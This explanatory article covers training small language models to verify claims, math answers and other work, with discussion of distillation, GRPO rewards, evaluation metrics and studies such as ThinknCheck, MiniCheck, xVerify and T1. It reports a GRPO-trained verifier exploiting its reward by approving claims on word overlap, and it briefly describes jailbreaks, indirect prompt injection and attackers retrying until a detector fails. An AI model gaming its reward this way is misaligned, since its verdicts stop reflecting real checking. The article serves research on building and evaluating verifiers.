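# Training small language models to check the work of others: distillation, dense rewards and transfer to unseen attacks

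## What it means to train a small model to check

A verifier is a model that judges whether a piece of work is right or acceptable. Verifiers are also called judges, auditors or detectors in some studies. The work may be a claim about a document, an answer to a mathematics problem, a program or a chatbot's reply. The model that produced it is the generator. Developers usually use very large models as verifiers, but researchers now also train small language models to do the checking, with between 100 million and 14 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts).

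*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) represents the task as a function V(x, r), where x is a problem and r is a response to it. V is 1 if the verifier accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. The verifier has no answer key. Many verifiers write out their reasoning, called the rationale, before giving a verdict. Others return a score, which allows best-of-N selection, in which the generator makes N attempts at one problem and the system keeps the one the verifier rates highest.

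Selection of this kind could help a lot, because generators often get a problem right at least once in many tries. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) pooled the attempts of all the systems on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a test of work at a computer's command line. A perfect verifier choosing from that pool would find a correct solution to 98.9% of the tasks. Real verifiers choose less well, and Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) call this shortfall the generation-verification gap in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*.

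### When checking is easier than producing

It is hard to find the prime factors of a large number but easy to check proposed factors by multiplying them. Similarly, a generator has to find a chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion, while a verifier only has to check each step of a chain it is given. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) offers this as an intuition for why a model may recognise a correct solution that it could not have found.

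The same asymmetry appears when models learn facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. Throughout training, they asked each model to supply the answer and to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. All eight learned to recognise the answer before they could supply it.

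Checking has less of an advantage over solving when the checker has to redo the work. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models grade one another's answers and found that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results. On hard problems their own solutions are often wrong, which leads them to reject correct work. In the hard set, the verifier's own reference solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of these wrongful rejections. A small model that cannot solve a problem therefore loses much of the advantage of checking.

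It also shrinks when the checker has to know the facts. A model needs less exposure to a fact to recognize it than to recall it, but it still needs some, and a small model has limited room to store facts. Davidson and colleagues found that smaller, distilled versions of commercial models lost more of their ability to reject false statements than of their ability to accept true ones. They also found that the open models, after learning an updated fact, still confirmed the old answer as well as the new one. Supplying the relevant document with each claim avoids much of this, because the verifier can check the claim against the document instead of relying on stored facts.

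Showing that work is wrong can be easier than showing that it is right. One input that breaks a program proves a flaw, but certifying that the program has none means ruling out failure on every input. Checking is even harder if the author hid the flaw on purpose.

### Why small verifiers are wanted

Checking an answer can take more resources than producing it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that beating a simple majority vote among sampled answers takes 10 to 128 times the computation per query. Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, found the same imbalance in a system that writes clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. They replaced the large generator with a local 4-billion-parameter model and used the large one only for notes that failed verification. Spending on generation over 250 encounters fell from $2.50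 to $0.73, but verification, which still ran on a hosted frontier model, made up most of the total bill both before and after. Verification also required sending the transcripts off the machine, so running the generator locally did not by itself keep them private.

*Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the payments company PayPal instead replaced the judge. PayPal needed to sort about 148,000 records of coding sessions to decide which ones should train an in-house model. A frontier model cost about $6.30 and took half an hour per 1,000 sessions. PayPal's own judge, built in versions with 4 and 27 billion parameters, handles the same number in about three minutes on one graphics processor, for about $0.06. Much of the saving comes from computing a probability for each allowed answer in a single pass instead of writing a response. On 200 held-out sessions, the two versions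 agreed with the frontier judge 91 to 92.5% of the time on whether a session belonged to the company's engineering domain, but only 68 to 69.5% of the time when choosing among eight finer categories. These figures measure agreement with the teacher, whose verdicts nobody checked against human ones.

Privacy was another reason, since the sessions contained source code and internal network addresses. Some organisations, such as the government agency in *RAGAL* (2026), let no data leave their premises, so they cannot use a frontier cloud model as judge. The developers ran a large judge locally instead, and it took 23.2 hours to produce 151 verdicts.

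Another consideration is provenance, which means knowing exactly which model gave a verdict. A provider can change a hosted model without its customers noticing, but an organisation that holds the weights can keep using the same version and reproduce an old score. Weng and colleagues found that their stored labels had become outdated. They ran two new frontier judges over 500 sessions, and where the two agreed, their label matched the stored one in only 26.9% of cases. Changes in models, prompts and categories had all contributed to the mismatch.

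### Three ways to train a verifier

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that teaches a model to reproduce example outputs. For a verifier, the simplest examples are items labeled "right" or "wrong" by people or by an automatic test. These labels are clean, but each one carries only a single bit of information and doesn't show where the error is.

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs, scores or reasoning of a larger one, the teacher. PayPal's judge is a simple example, trained on a frontier model's verdicts on fewer than 2,000 sessions. Scores give the student more information than verdicts. Scores of 0.95 and 0.55 may both mean "accept", but the student can learn from the difference which case was close. Rationales give it still more, because they contain the steps that led to the verdict. The training is often ordinary SFT, and it counts as distillation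 because the targets come from the teacher. The student can also learn the teacher's mistakes.

Another drawback of a fixed set of teacher texts is that the student is trained on the teacher's reasoning, but in use it has to continue its own, including any false starts. On-policy training addresses this by using outputs the model has just produced. In on-policy distillation, the student generates text and the teacher scores it, sometimes token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one).

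Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The verifier writes a rationale and a verdict, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Most of the work on small verifiers uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and a quirk in its arithmetic explains much of the interest in richer rewards.

### Groups that teach nothing

GRPO samples a group of G outputs for the same prompt and compares them with one another. Output i, with reward r_i, receives the advantage

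A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G).

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. Many implementations also divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation, which changes the scale but not the argument. Suppose a verifier judges one claim eight times and gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If six verdicts are correct, the mean reward is 0.75, so each correct output has an advantage of +0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the eight outputs, even though generating them took compute.

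How often this happens depends on the success rate p. If the outputs are independent, all G succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so a group gives no signal with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

For p = 0.9 and G = 8, the chance that a group gives no signal is 43%. By symmetry it is also 43% for p = 0.1, and *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) works through that case. At p = 0.5 it is under 1%, and *Learning on the Job* (2025) derives that the signal is largest at that rate. A verifier that guesses between yes and no is right half the time, so it gets plenty of signal, but the signal rewards lucky verdicts along with whatever reasoning came before them. As the verifier improves, more of its groups give no signal because every verdict in them is correct.

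The average success rate understates how many groups give no training signal. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. With groups of two, the average success rate of 32.5% predicts that 56% of groups will be uniform, meaning all correct or all wrong. The measured share was 90%, because the model never solved 57.5% of the problems and always solved another 22.5%. With groups of four, 69% of the 800 logged groups gave no signal, and training raised accuracy only from 25.5% to 28.4%. Groups of eight brought it to 81.7%. Sampling more outputs per problem can therefore be enough to fix the problem, though it takes more computation. One alternative is to resample until a group is mixed. Another is to drop the group mean and give every correct output +1 and every wrong one −1, which reached 73.8% with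 groups of four.

Another remedy is to change the reward. A sparse reward is a single right-or-wrong score for a whole output, as in the examples so far. A dense reward is any finer signal: a graded score, a score for each step, or a teacher's signal on each token. For instance, if a verifier states its confidence as a probability, a reward such as the Brier reward can score that probability. Eight correct verdicts will then usually get different scores, so subtracting their mean no longer reduces them all to zero.

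Bansal and colleagues compared sparse and dense rewards on a model of 1.7 billion parameters that rewrites search queries. Only 6.5% of groups gave any signal under a sparse reward, against about 44% under their full dense reward. They also tested a dense reward without expert criteria, which scored how high the answer ranked in the search results and lowered the score for unfaithful or badly formed queries. It gave a signal in 41.4% of groups, but the trained model found the answer among the top three results for 71.9% of questions, the same as with no rewriting. Adding criteria from human experts raised that to 74.0%, which suggests that the benefit of a dense reward depends on what it scores as well as how often it gives a signal.

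### Measuring a verifier when errors are rare

Plain accuracy is a poor measure for a checker. If 95 items in 100 are good, a checker that approves everything is 95% accurate. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of good items judged correctly and the share of bad items judged correctly. The checker that approves everything scores 100% on the good items and 0% on the bad ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the level of chance.

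Unlike balanced accuracy, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the verifier's threshold for accepting or rejecting an item. It is the probability that the verifier scores a random positive item above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A user can't judge from either number how far to trust a flag. Suppose a checker is right on 78% of good items and 78% of bad ones, and it checks 100 items, of which 5 are bad. It would flag about 4 of the 5 bad items and wrongly flag about 21 of the 95 good ones, so only about 16% of its flags would be right. For half of them to be right, the checker would have to approve about 96% of good items while still catching as many bad ones.

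The same arithmetic applies to published verifiers. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of cases are attacks and the threshold is meant to catch 80% of them, it raises about 12 false alerts for every true one. The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the harmless cases, and is 11.7% if all of them are ordinary but 3.9% if all are difficult. Using a large model does not by itself solve this problem. In *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests models that check citations, only 4.0% of the flags from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 would be correct if 2% of entries were bad. Best-of-N selection is less demanding because the verifier only has to rank a good attempt above the bad ones.

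### Four ways the material can change

Test items are out-of-distribution when they differ in kind from the training data. Four such differences matter for verifiers, and they cause different errors.

With a new source, the task stays the same but the items come from another dataset, publisher or subject. A verifier may have learned a pattern from its training set, such as a typical length for false claims, that does not hold elsewhere. Researchers can check for this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, in which they train on all but one dataset and test on the remaining one.

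Zhou and colleagues sorted problems by how often their 15 models solved them. On harder problems, the verifiers accepted fewer of the correct responses, while their rate of catching wrong responses showed no clear trend. Verifiers that were better at solving problems were also better at checking them, but on hard mathematics their balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, even for the most capable.

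Wrong answers from a stronger generator are more likely to get past a verifier. Qwen2.5-72B, used as a verifier, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from the small Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong generators tend to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which is harder to spot than the contradictions and obvious slips of weak ones. An unchanged verifier can therefore get worse when its owner upgrades the model it checks.

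An attack type is a family of deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave or a verifier err. Jailbreaks, for example, are prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules, while indirect prompt injection hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. A detector trained only on jailbreaks may not recognize an injection. An adversary chooses the inputs and can keep trying until one gets past the detector, so average performance on known attacks may overstate the protection. The effect of a new attack type is also hard to isolate in an experiment, because a dataset of injections usually differs from one of jailbreaks in length, format and topic too. A drop in score between them could come from any of these differences.

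## A 1-billion-parameter model that checks claims against documents

In one common checking task, the verifier receives a document and a claim and must decide whether the document supports the claim. Developers use such verifiers to catch chatbots that misreport the sources they summarise. The document supplies the facts, but the verifier still has to read carefully, because a single sentence may contain several facts and the support for one of them may depend on two or three passages.

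In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter verifier that writes a short rationale and then answers yes or no. Its balanced accuracy on the task's standard benchmark is 78.1%, against 77.4% for MiniCheck, a specialised 7-billion-parameter verifier that gives no rationale. Rao and colleagues attribute this result to the rationales, which their model learned to write from a larger model.

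### MiniCheck and its synthetic errors

In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) tried to replace GPT-4 as a checker. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to construct training examples of the subtle errors that language models make, because most human-labelled collections of such errors were small and meant for testing.

One method starts from a human-written claim. GPT-3.5 splits it into single facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all these sentences, and other documents that each omit one. The full document supports the claim, and the others usually don't. The other method starts from a real document. GPT-4 summarises a passage in one sentence, a program deletes the passage's sentences one at a time, and a language model judges which facts in the summary are still supported. Both methods pair the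 same claim with documents that support it and very similar ones that don't, so a verifier can't succeed by looking at the claim alone.

This produced 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from ANLI, an older dataset for judging whether one text follows from another, and trained three small models to answer without a rationale. They tested the models on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they assembled from ten human-labelled datasets. The best of the three, with 770 million parameters, averaged 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the 13,000 test items cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4. Splitting claims into separate facts before checking them did not help.

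How the examples were built mattered more than their number. AlignScore, an earlier verifier trained on 4.7 million examples, scored 70.4%. As a shortcut, Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4 write summaries and then insert errors into them. A model trained on those examples scored below chance on the examples built from human-written claims.

The company Bespoke Labs later applied the recipe to a 7-billion-parameter model, using synthetic examples generated by Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model. Rao and colleagues chose this version as their main comparison.

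### Distilling rationales

ThinknCheck's teacher explained its verdicts, whereas MiniCheck's teachers supplied only documents, claims and labels. Rao and colleagues took 30,400 document-claim pairs that already had human labels and asked GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, to reason briefly about each pair and then answer yes or no, without showing it the label. They dropped the roughly 21% of pairs where its answer disagreed with the human label, which left 24,100. They read a random sample of 100 rationales and found them accurate. They decided against using DeepSeek R1, a larger reasoning model, as the teacher because its rationales were too long.

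The student was Gemma3 1B, an open model from Google, with each weight stored in 4 bits. Its weights take up about half a gigabyte, compared with 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model at the more usual 16 bits. Each training text contained, in order, the document, the claim, the teacher's rationale and the verdict. Rao and colleagues set aside a fifth of the pairs for development and trained the student on the rest in one pass of ordinary SFT.

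A rationale gives the student more to learn from than a verdict alone. It can also help when the trained model checks a claim, because the model writes about each fact first and can draw on what it wrote to reach a verdict.

The filter stops the student from imitating arguments for wrong verdicts, but it lets through bad arguments for right ones. It also removes the pairs that were hardest for GPT-4o-mini, so the student trains on easier material than it is tested on. Some disagreements, however, come from wrong labels or ambiguous items rather than teacher mistakes. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found both problems in fact-verification benchmarks, and dropping such pairs improves the training data. Rao and colleagues did not examine how many of the 6,300 discarded pairs had these problems and how many were teacher mistakes.

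### The comparison with MiniCheck

The table gives the scores, in per cent, that Rao and colleagues report. The first two columns show balanced accuracy, and the last shows plain accuracy on a set with equal numbers of true and false claims.

| Verifier | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact (science) | GSMClaims (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinknCheck, 1B | 78.1 | 64.7 | 52.2 |
| Same model trained without rationales | 57.5 | 21.7 | 49.4 |
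| MiniCheck, 7B | 77.4 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| ThinknCheck-Science, 1B | 79.2 | 66.4 | 61.0 |

ThinknCheck's 30,400 training pairs are the development split of LLM-AggreFact, and the 78.1% comes from the test split. The splits contain different items from the same datasets, so the test data has the same kinds of documents, sources of claims and labelling conventions as the training data. Tang and colleagues created the splits for four of the original ten datasets by randomly dividing the data in half, keeping responses to the same query together.

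The benchmark is in-distribution for ThinknCheck, an advantage MiniCheck did not have. Bespoke Labs' *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, the documentation for the 7-billion-parameter version, states that the model never saw the benchmark in training and that the company chose its data sources independently of it. Other systems on the public ranking were also not trained on the benchmark, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*.

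Even limited use of the development split can raise a model's score by more than the 0.7-point gap between them. *FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) used that split only to choose a threshold for each dataset. On the ten original datasets, its averages for AlignScore and the three small MiniCheck models are about 0.5 to 2 points higher than those Tang and colleagues obtained with a fixed threshold. ThinknCheck was trained on the same split.

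There are also two smaller reasons to doubt the gap. First, Bespoke Labs' scoring code computes balanced accuracy for each dataset and averages the results, but Rao and colleagues do not say whether they did the same or pooled all the items. If they pooled the items, RAGTruth would probably dominate the score, because the test set grew from about 13,000 to 29,300 items after this eleventh dataset joined the benchmark. Second, ThinknCheck samples its output at random, so another run could give somewhat different verdicts. Rao and colleagues report that the gap is statistically significant, but their test only accounts for the choice of test items, not for variation between runs.

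The safer conclusion is therefore that a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the kind of material in a benchmark can match a 7-billion-parameter model that has never seen that kind of material. This is still useful to an organisation that has labelled examples from its own documents. ThinknCheck reduces computation by less than the sevenfold difference in size suggests, because it writes its rationale token by token, while MiniCheck returns a probability directly. That probability also lets the user adjust the threshold. Rao and colleagues leave getting reliable confidence scores from ThinknCheck to future work.

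### How much the rationales add

To isolate the effect of the rationales, Rao and colleagues trained the same model on the same pairs with the same settings, but taught it to produce only the verdict. Its balanced accuracy was 57.5%, 20.6 points below ThinknCheck and barely above the 55.7% of Gemma3 1B before any training. Asking the untrained model to reason before answering lowered its score to 51.4%, so reasoning helped only after the model had learned from the teacher's examples.

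The 57.5% is surprisingly low for a verifier trained to give only verdicts. The 770-million-parameter MiniCheck also gives only verdicts, and it scored 74.7% without training on the benchmark. A FactCG model less than half the size of ThinknCheck reached 77.2% with thresholds chosen on the development split. Small models can evidently do this task well without writing rationales, so something other than the lack of rationales probably held back the verdict-only version.

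One likely cause is an imbalance in the labels. For a later experiment, Rao and colleagues gave "yes" examples a weight of 0.6356 and "no" examples a weight of 2.3435. The usual formula sets the weight of a class to 1/(2s), where s is its share of the data, so these weights imply that about 79% of the labels were "yes". A model trained only on verdicts may therefore drift towards always answering "yes", which leaves its balanced accuracy near chance. The training settings may also have suited long targets better than one-word ones, and Rao and colleagues did not tune the settings separately for each. The filter further disadvantaged the version without rationales by discarding 6,300 pairs whose human labels that version could have learned from.

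The rationales clearly made this training recipe work, but they would probably add less than 20.6 points to a verifier whose verdict-only training had gone well.

### Science and arithmetic

ThinknCheck was not trained on SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with evidence. It scored 64.7% on SciFact, while MiniCheck scored 50.0%. Rao and colleagues present the difference as evidence that reasoning helps a verifier generalise.

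A score of exactly 50.0% suggests that MiniCheck gave every claim the same answer. *GraphCheck* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 78.1% for MiniCheck on 809 SciFact claims, compared with 71.7% for AlignScore and 83.2% for GPT-4o. The two studies may have used different claims and different versions of MiniCheck, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 28 points. More likely, something went wrong in how Rao and colleagues ran MiniCheck on SciFact, for instance in the input format. ThinknCheck's 64.7% does show some transfer to science. It is close to the 62.2% that *GraphCheck* reports for Llama3 8B, a general-purpose model not specially trained to check claims.

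The version without rationales scored 21.7%, which is even harder to interpret because it is far below chance. Reversing all its answers would give 78.3%, well above ThinknCheck's score. Rao and colleagues take the low score as confirmation that reasoning drives generalisation, but a lack of reasoning would only bring a model down to chance.

A model can score below chance if it has learned a pattern that is reversed in new data, as happened to the model Tang and colleagues trained on inserted errors. But the pattern would have to be very strong to explain this score, and this model barely beats chance even on the benchmark it trained on. A scoring fault seems more likely. The scoring program might have reversed the answers, or it might have marked every answer it could not read as wrong. In the second case, a model that guesses at random would score 21.7% if about 57% of its answers were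 unreadable. Until someone finds the cause, the figure is not evidence for or against rationales.

Rao and colleagues built the arithmetic test, GSMClaims, from the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They used GPT-4o to turn each problem into a short document and two claims, one with the correct result and one with a plausible wrong result, which gave 2,634 claims. A verifier has to do the calculation to tell the correct claims from the wrong ones. ThinknCheck got 52.2% right and MiniCheck 51.3%. With a sampling error of about one point, neither is much better than guessing. ThinknCheck was trained on rationales that mostly matched claims to text, and it did not learn to calculate from them.

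To address this, Rao and colleagues trained another version, ThinknCheck-Science, with 614 more examples from SciFact and 398 from GSMClaims. Its accuracy on GSMClaims rose to 61.0%. They do not say whether they removed the 398 training claims from the test. If those claims were still in the test and the model got all of them right, its accuracy on the others would be about 54%. The model's score on LLM-AggreFact also rose, to 79.2%, so the added data did not harm its general checking.

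### Rationale length

Rao and colleagues also sorted ThinknCheck's outputs on LLM-AggreFact into ten equal groups by rationale length. Balanced accuracy was highest for rationales of medium length and lower for the shortest and longest ones.

When the rationale is very short, the model tends to accept claims too easily, often because the claim and the document share words. When the rationale is very long, the model tends to reject claims that the document supports, often because it fails to combine evidence from several places.

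Asking for medium-length rationales might not make the model more accurate. Rao and colleagues point out that difficult claims tend to produce long rationales, and the model might get those claims wrong at any length. Testing this would require having the model judge the same claims with rationales of different lengths. Length could still help a user decide which verdicts to check by hand.

### Reinforcement learning and the word-overlap shortcut

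Rao and colleagues then tried GRPO in place of imitation. For each claim the model wrote five outputs, and each output received the reward

R = 0.5 × format + accuracy.

The format term is +1 if the output contains both a rationale and a verdict, and −1 otherwise. The accuracy term is positive for a right verdict and negative for a wrong one, and it counts for more when the correct answer is "no" because there are fewer such examples. The reward does not depend on the content of the rationale.

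This lowered the untrained model's balanced accuracy from 55.7% to 52.6%. Starting from a model that had already had some SFT, it gave 74.2%, compared with 78.1% for SFT alone. Rao and colleagues read the outputs and found that the model had drifted towards a shortcut, often answering yes when a claim reused phrases from the document, without checking whether the document supported the claim.

The reward encourages the shortcut of judging a claim by the words it shares with the document. With the class weights, a model that always answers yes gets an average accuracy reward of zero, because its gains on supported claims cancel its losses on the others. The shortcut scores higher than that whenever unsupported claims tend to contain words that the document lacks. A yes based on shared words also gets the same reward as a yes based on careful reading. The accuracy term is sparse too, so it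 gives no signal when all five verdicts agree.

These results are weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general. Rao and colleagues tried one simple reward for 400 steps and call the result negative for that configuration. The comparison between 74.2% and 78.1% is also unclear. Reinforcement learning started from a checkpoint labelled "SFT-400", while a full pass of SFT would take about 1,200 steps at the stated batch size. If the label refers to steps, the starting model had completed only a third of that pass. Rao and colleagues do not report the checkpoint's score, so reinforcement learning may have made the model better or worse. Reinforcement learning did help in experiments with 1.5-billion-parameter code verifiers, described in a later section.

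Reliance on shared words was also ThinknCheck's most common type of error on LLM-AggreFact. Lei and colleagues devised a test that can expose a related weakness in any verifier. They took claims that need at least two sentences of evidence and deleted some of that evidence from the document, so that it no longer fully supported the claim. A verifier that connects the evidence should accept the claim with the original document and reject it with the shortened one. Of the claims that the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck correctly accepted, it rejected only 37% after the deletion. The best FactCG model, which had trained on claims that link several facts, rejected 54%. Rao and colleagues did not run this kind of test on ThinknCheck, so it is unclear how far its verdicts depend on the evidence its rationales describe.

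## Checking mathematical answers, and what distillation fails to pass on

ThinknCheck could usually tell whether a document supported a claim, but it did little better than chance when the claim depended on a calculation. Research on mathematical answers helps explain why, because it tested verifiers with different amounts of help. A verifier that has the correct answer only needs to recognise it in another form, while one without it has to judge the solution itself. If the generator will revise its work, the verifier also has to explain what went wrong.

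### Matching an answer to a known one

Developers who test a model on mathematics usually have an answer key, but the model may give its answer after pages of reasoning that contain several provisional answers, and may write 2700 as "2.7 × 10³" or "two thousand seven hundred". Programs that apply fixed matching rules often miss such answers. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) replaced these programs with language models trained to read the question, the whole response and the reference answer, and then reply "correct" or "incorrect".

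One problem in their data is to find how many dogs are in a pool with Daisy and Rose if there are 24 legs and paws in total. The response divides 24 by 2 to get twelve people, subtracts Daisy and Rose, and concludes that there are ten dogs. A verifier with the reference answer, 5, can reject the response because it ends with 10, without finding the mistake in the reasoning.

Chen and colleagues collected 191,600 responses from 19 models to questions from 24 datasets, which cover mathematics, multiple choice, short factual answers and classification. GPT-4o labelled a selection of these twice, with different instructions each time. People checked every item in the test sets, but in the training set they checked only the harder mathematics and the items where the two labels disagreed. GPT-4o also rewrote mathematical answers in several equivalent forms, so that the verifiers would learn to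 recognise the same answer in different notation. The verifiers were therefore trained by distilling GPT-4o's verdicts, with some human correction and no rationales.

Chen and colleagues trained 14 verifiers, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 43,204 examples. On test items from the same datasets and generators, the smallest was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 96.4% for GPT-4o answering directly. On an out-of-distribution set they built from seven datasets not used in training, the smallest verifier scored 95.5% and GPT-4o 96.2%. This set tests new questions more than new generators, because only 19% of its responses come from the four models absent from training.

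Although the overall drop was small, the smallest verifier's F1 score in mathematics fell from 93.7% to 80.0%. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that are accepted. Part of the fall came from the new problems being harder. Only about a fifth of the responses were correct, compared with over 40% before, and F1 tends to fall when correct answers are rarer. The published scores also imply that the verifier accepted 314 of at least 391 correct answers, so it rejected about one in five or more, while it accepted at most about 5% of the wrong ones. A 14-billion-parameter version accepted 382 correct answers.

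The smallest verifier's main weakness was therefore failing to recognise correct answers. Deciding whether two expressions are equal can take some algebra, which may be why size helped. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) similarly reports that other verifiers trained to compare answers agreed with the reference labels less than 90% of the time, mainly because they rejected correct answers. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model without this training, reached 92.3%.

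A half-billion-parameter model can learn to find the final answer in a long response and match it to a reference answer across many formats. The model relies entirely on the reference to determine which answer is right.

### Checking without a reference

In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) asked whether small models could check their own solutions without a reference. They used SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. Each model wrote 64 solutions to a problem, then scored them as a verifier. The system added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total.

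For the distillation, GPT-4o-mini wrote step-by-step assessments of solutions to about 7,500 training problems each from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (harder competition problems). The small models learned to reproduce these assessments through SFT.

On GSM8K this helped all three models. On MATH500, a test set of 500 competition problems, the distilled 1-billion-parameter verifier led to 45.4% correct answers, compared with 45.8% for a majority vote among the same 64 solutions. The verifier had learned to write assessments in the teacher's style, but using them did not improve on the majority vote.

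An example from Kang and colleagues shows how such an assessment can fail. The task is to find x when half of 3x − 9 equals x + 37. The solution multiplies both sides by 2, but it writes the right-hand side as 2x + 374 when it should be 2x + 74. From there it correctly derives x = 383. The distilled verifier went through the solution line by line but didn't do the arithmetic in the faulty step. It called the multiplication accurate because multiplying by 2 removes the fraction, and it approved the answer.

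With the tool, the same small model writes a short Python program instead. The program passes the equation (3x − 9)/2 = x + 37 to an algebra library, which finds x = 83. The program then compares this with 383 and prints "False", so the system discards the solution. The model still has to turn the word problem into an equation, but it no longer has to calculate. By solving the problem again, the program also produces the reference answer that the verifier lacked.

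### What the tool adds

In the full system, the model writes four programs for each solution. A solution passes if at least one program prints "True", and the distilled verifier then scores the solutions that pass. GPT-4o-mini also supplied the training examples for the programs, so writing them is a distilled skill. The table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly with 64 solutions per problem.

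| Model and test | Majority vote | Distilled verifier | Distilled verifier and tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M, MATH500 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, MATH500 | 42.8 | 44.6 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH500 | 45.8 | 45.4 | 50.6 |
| SmolLM2 360M, GSM8K | 28.5 | 31.4 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, GSM8K | 61.7 | 66.0 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 69.5 | 71.9 | 74.6 |

When Kang and colleagues replaced the program with a second round of written assessment, the 1-billion-parameter model reached only 46.0% on MATH500, so checking twice does not by itself explain the gain. The programs also use fewer tokens, at 611 per solution compared with 4,431 for the written assessments, of which the system averages eight.

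The programs may even account for most of the improvement. Kang and colleagues also tried a distilled verifier that scores each step of a solution without writing an assessment. On MATH500 it reached 47.4% alone and 53.2% with the tool, but the programs reached 52.4% without any other verifier. Adding the verifier to the programs therefore gained four problems out of 500.

For individual solutions from the 1-billion-parameter model, the published figures imply that the tool cut the share of wrong solutions accepted from about 18% to 8%. The share of correct solutions accepted also fell, from 78% to 74%, because some programs were faulty. In one case, a program rejected the correct answer, 3√3/4, because it computed 27/16 as a decimal before taking the square root, and the result did not exactly equal the symbolic expression.

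The tool helped most in algebra, number theory and counting. Results fell in geometry and on the hardest problems, where the question is harder to turn into a program. A program also can't reveal that the model misread the question if the code repeats the mistake.

On MATH500, a 1-billion-parameter verifier with the tool beat a distilled 8-billion-parameter verifier without it. The 1-billion-parameter system also beat Llama 3.1 8B at solving problems, but it used 64 checked solutions, while the larger model gave a single answer.

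A later paper, *AMTFV* (2026), lets the verifier pause its reasoning during a check, send a calculation to a set of mathematical tools and continue with the result. In one example, a chocolate bar costs c and a vanilla bar costs c + 2. One customer buys one chocolate bar and three vanilla bars, another buys five chocolate bars, and the proposed total is 8c + 6. The verifier uses a tool to simplify c + 3(c + 2) + 5c − (8c + 6). The result is c rather than zero, so the proposed total is wrong.

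### Is memory the limit?

Kang and colleagues attribute the failures to limited memory. They consider a verifier that judges whether a + b = c, where a and b are whole numbers below M. There are about 2M³ combinations of a, b and c. Using an existing theorem about memorisation, they argue that a nearly perfect verifier must store an amount of information that grows at least as fast as M³. A verifier with a tool that checks the sum needs to store none of this information.

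This argument treats every sum as a separate fact. A person who knows column addition can check sums they have never seen, and a model might learn a similar procedure. The argument also assumes that the model always uses the tool correctly, but the faulty programs show that it doesn't.

Their own pilot experiment suggests that memory is not the whole explanation. They asked untrained Llama models to check calculations with three to ten three-digit numbers, where the wrong totals were within 5% of the right ones. The 1-billion-parameter model got much worse as the calculations grew longer, while the 3-billion-parameter model stayed reliable. Ten three-digit numbers can be chosen in far too many ways for any model to have stored the totals, so the larger model must have used some procedure.

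The smaller model may also have learned the procedure but make more mistakes carrying it out. A model that gets each addition right 97% of the time would get all nine additions in a ten-number sum right only 76% of the time. If such mistakes are the cause, better arithmetic training could reduce them, whereas overcoming a strict memory limit would require a larger model or a tool. Letting the 1-billion-parameter model write and run code removed most of its decline, but this result fits both explanations.

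Limited memory is a better explanation for failures on facts, since a model can't calculate a date it never learned. For questions on health, economics and history, Kang and colleagues replaced the Python programs with a search that retrieved three Wikipedia abstracts, and the small model checked the solution's statements against them. This generally improved on the distilled verifier, but less consistently than in mathematics, because the search did not always find useful text. Documents that GPT-4o wrote for each question helped more, but they may have contained the answer, so the result partly reflects GPT-4o's knowledge.

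Distillation did pass on the skill of turning a problem into a program. The 1-billion-parameter model's programs gave the same verdict as the teacher's 77% of the time, compared with 79% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The models still needed the tool to do the calculation and documents to supply facts they lacked.

### Feedback that guides revision

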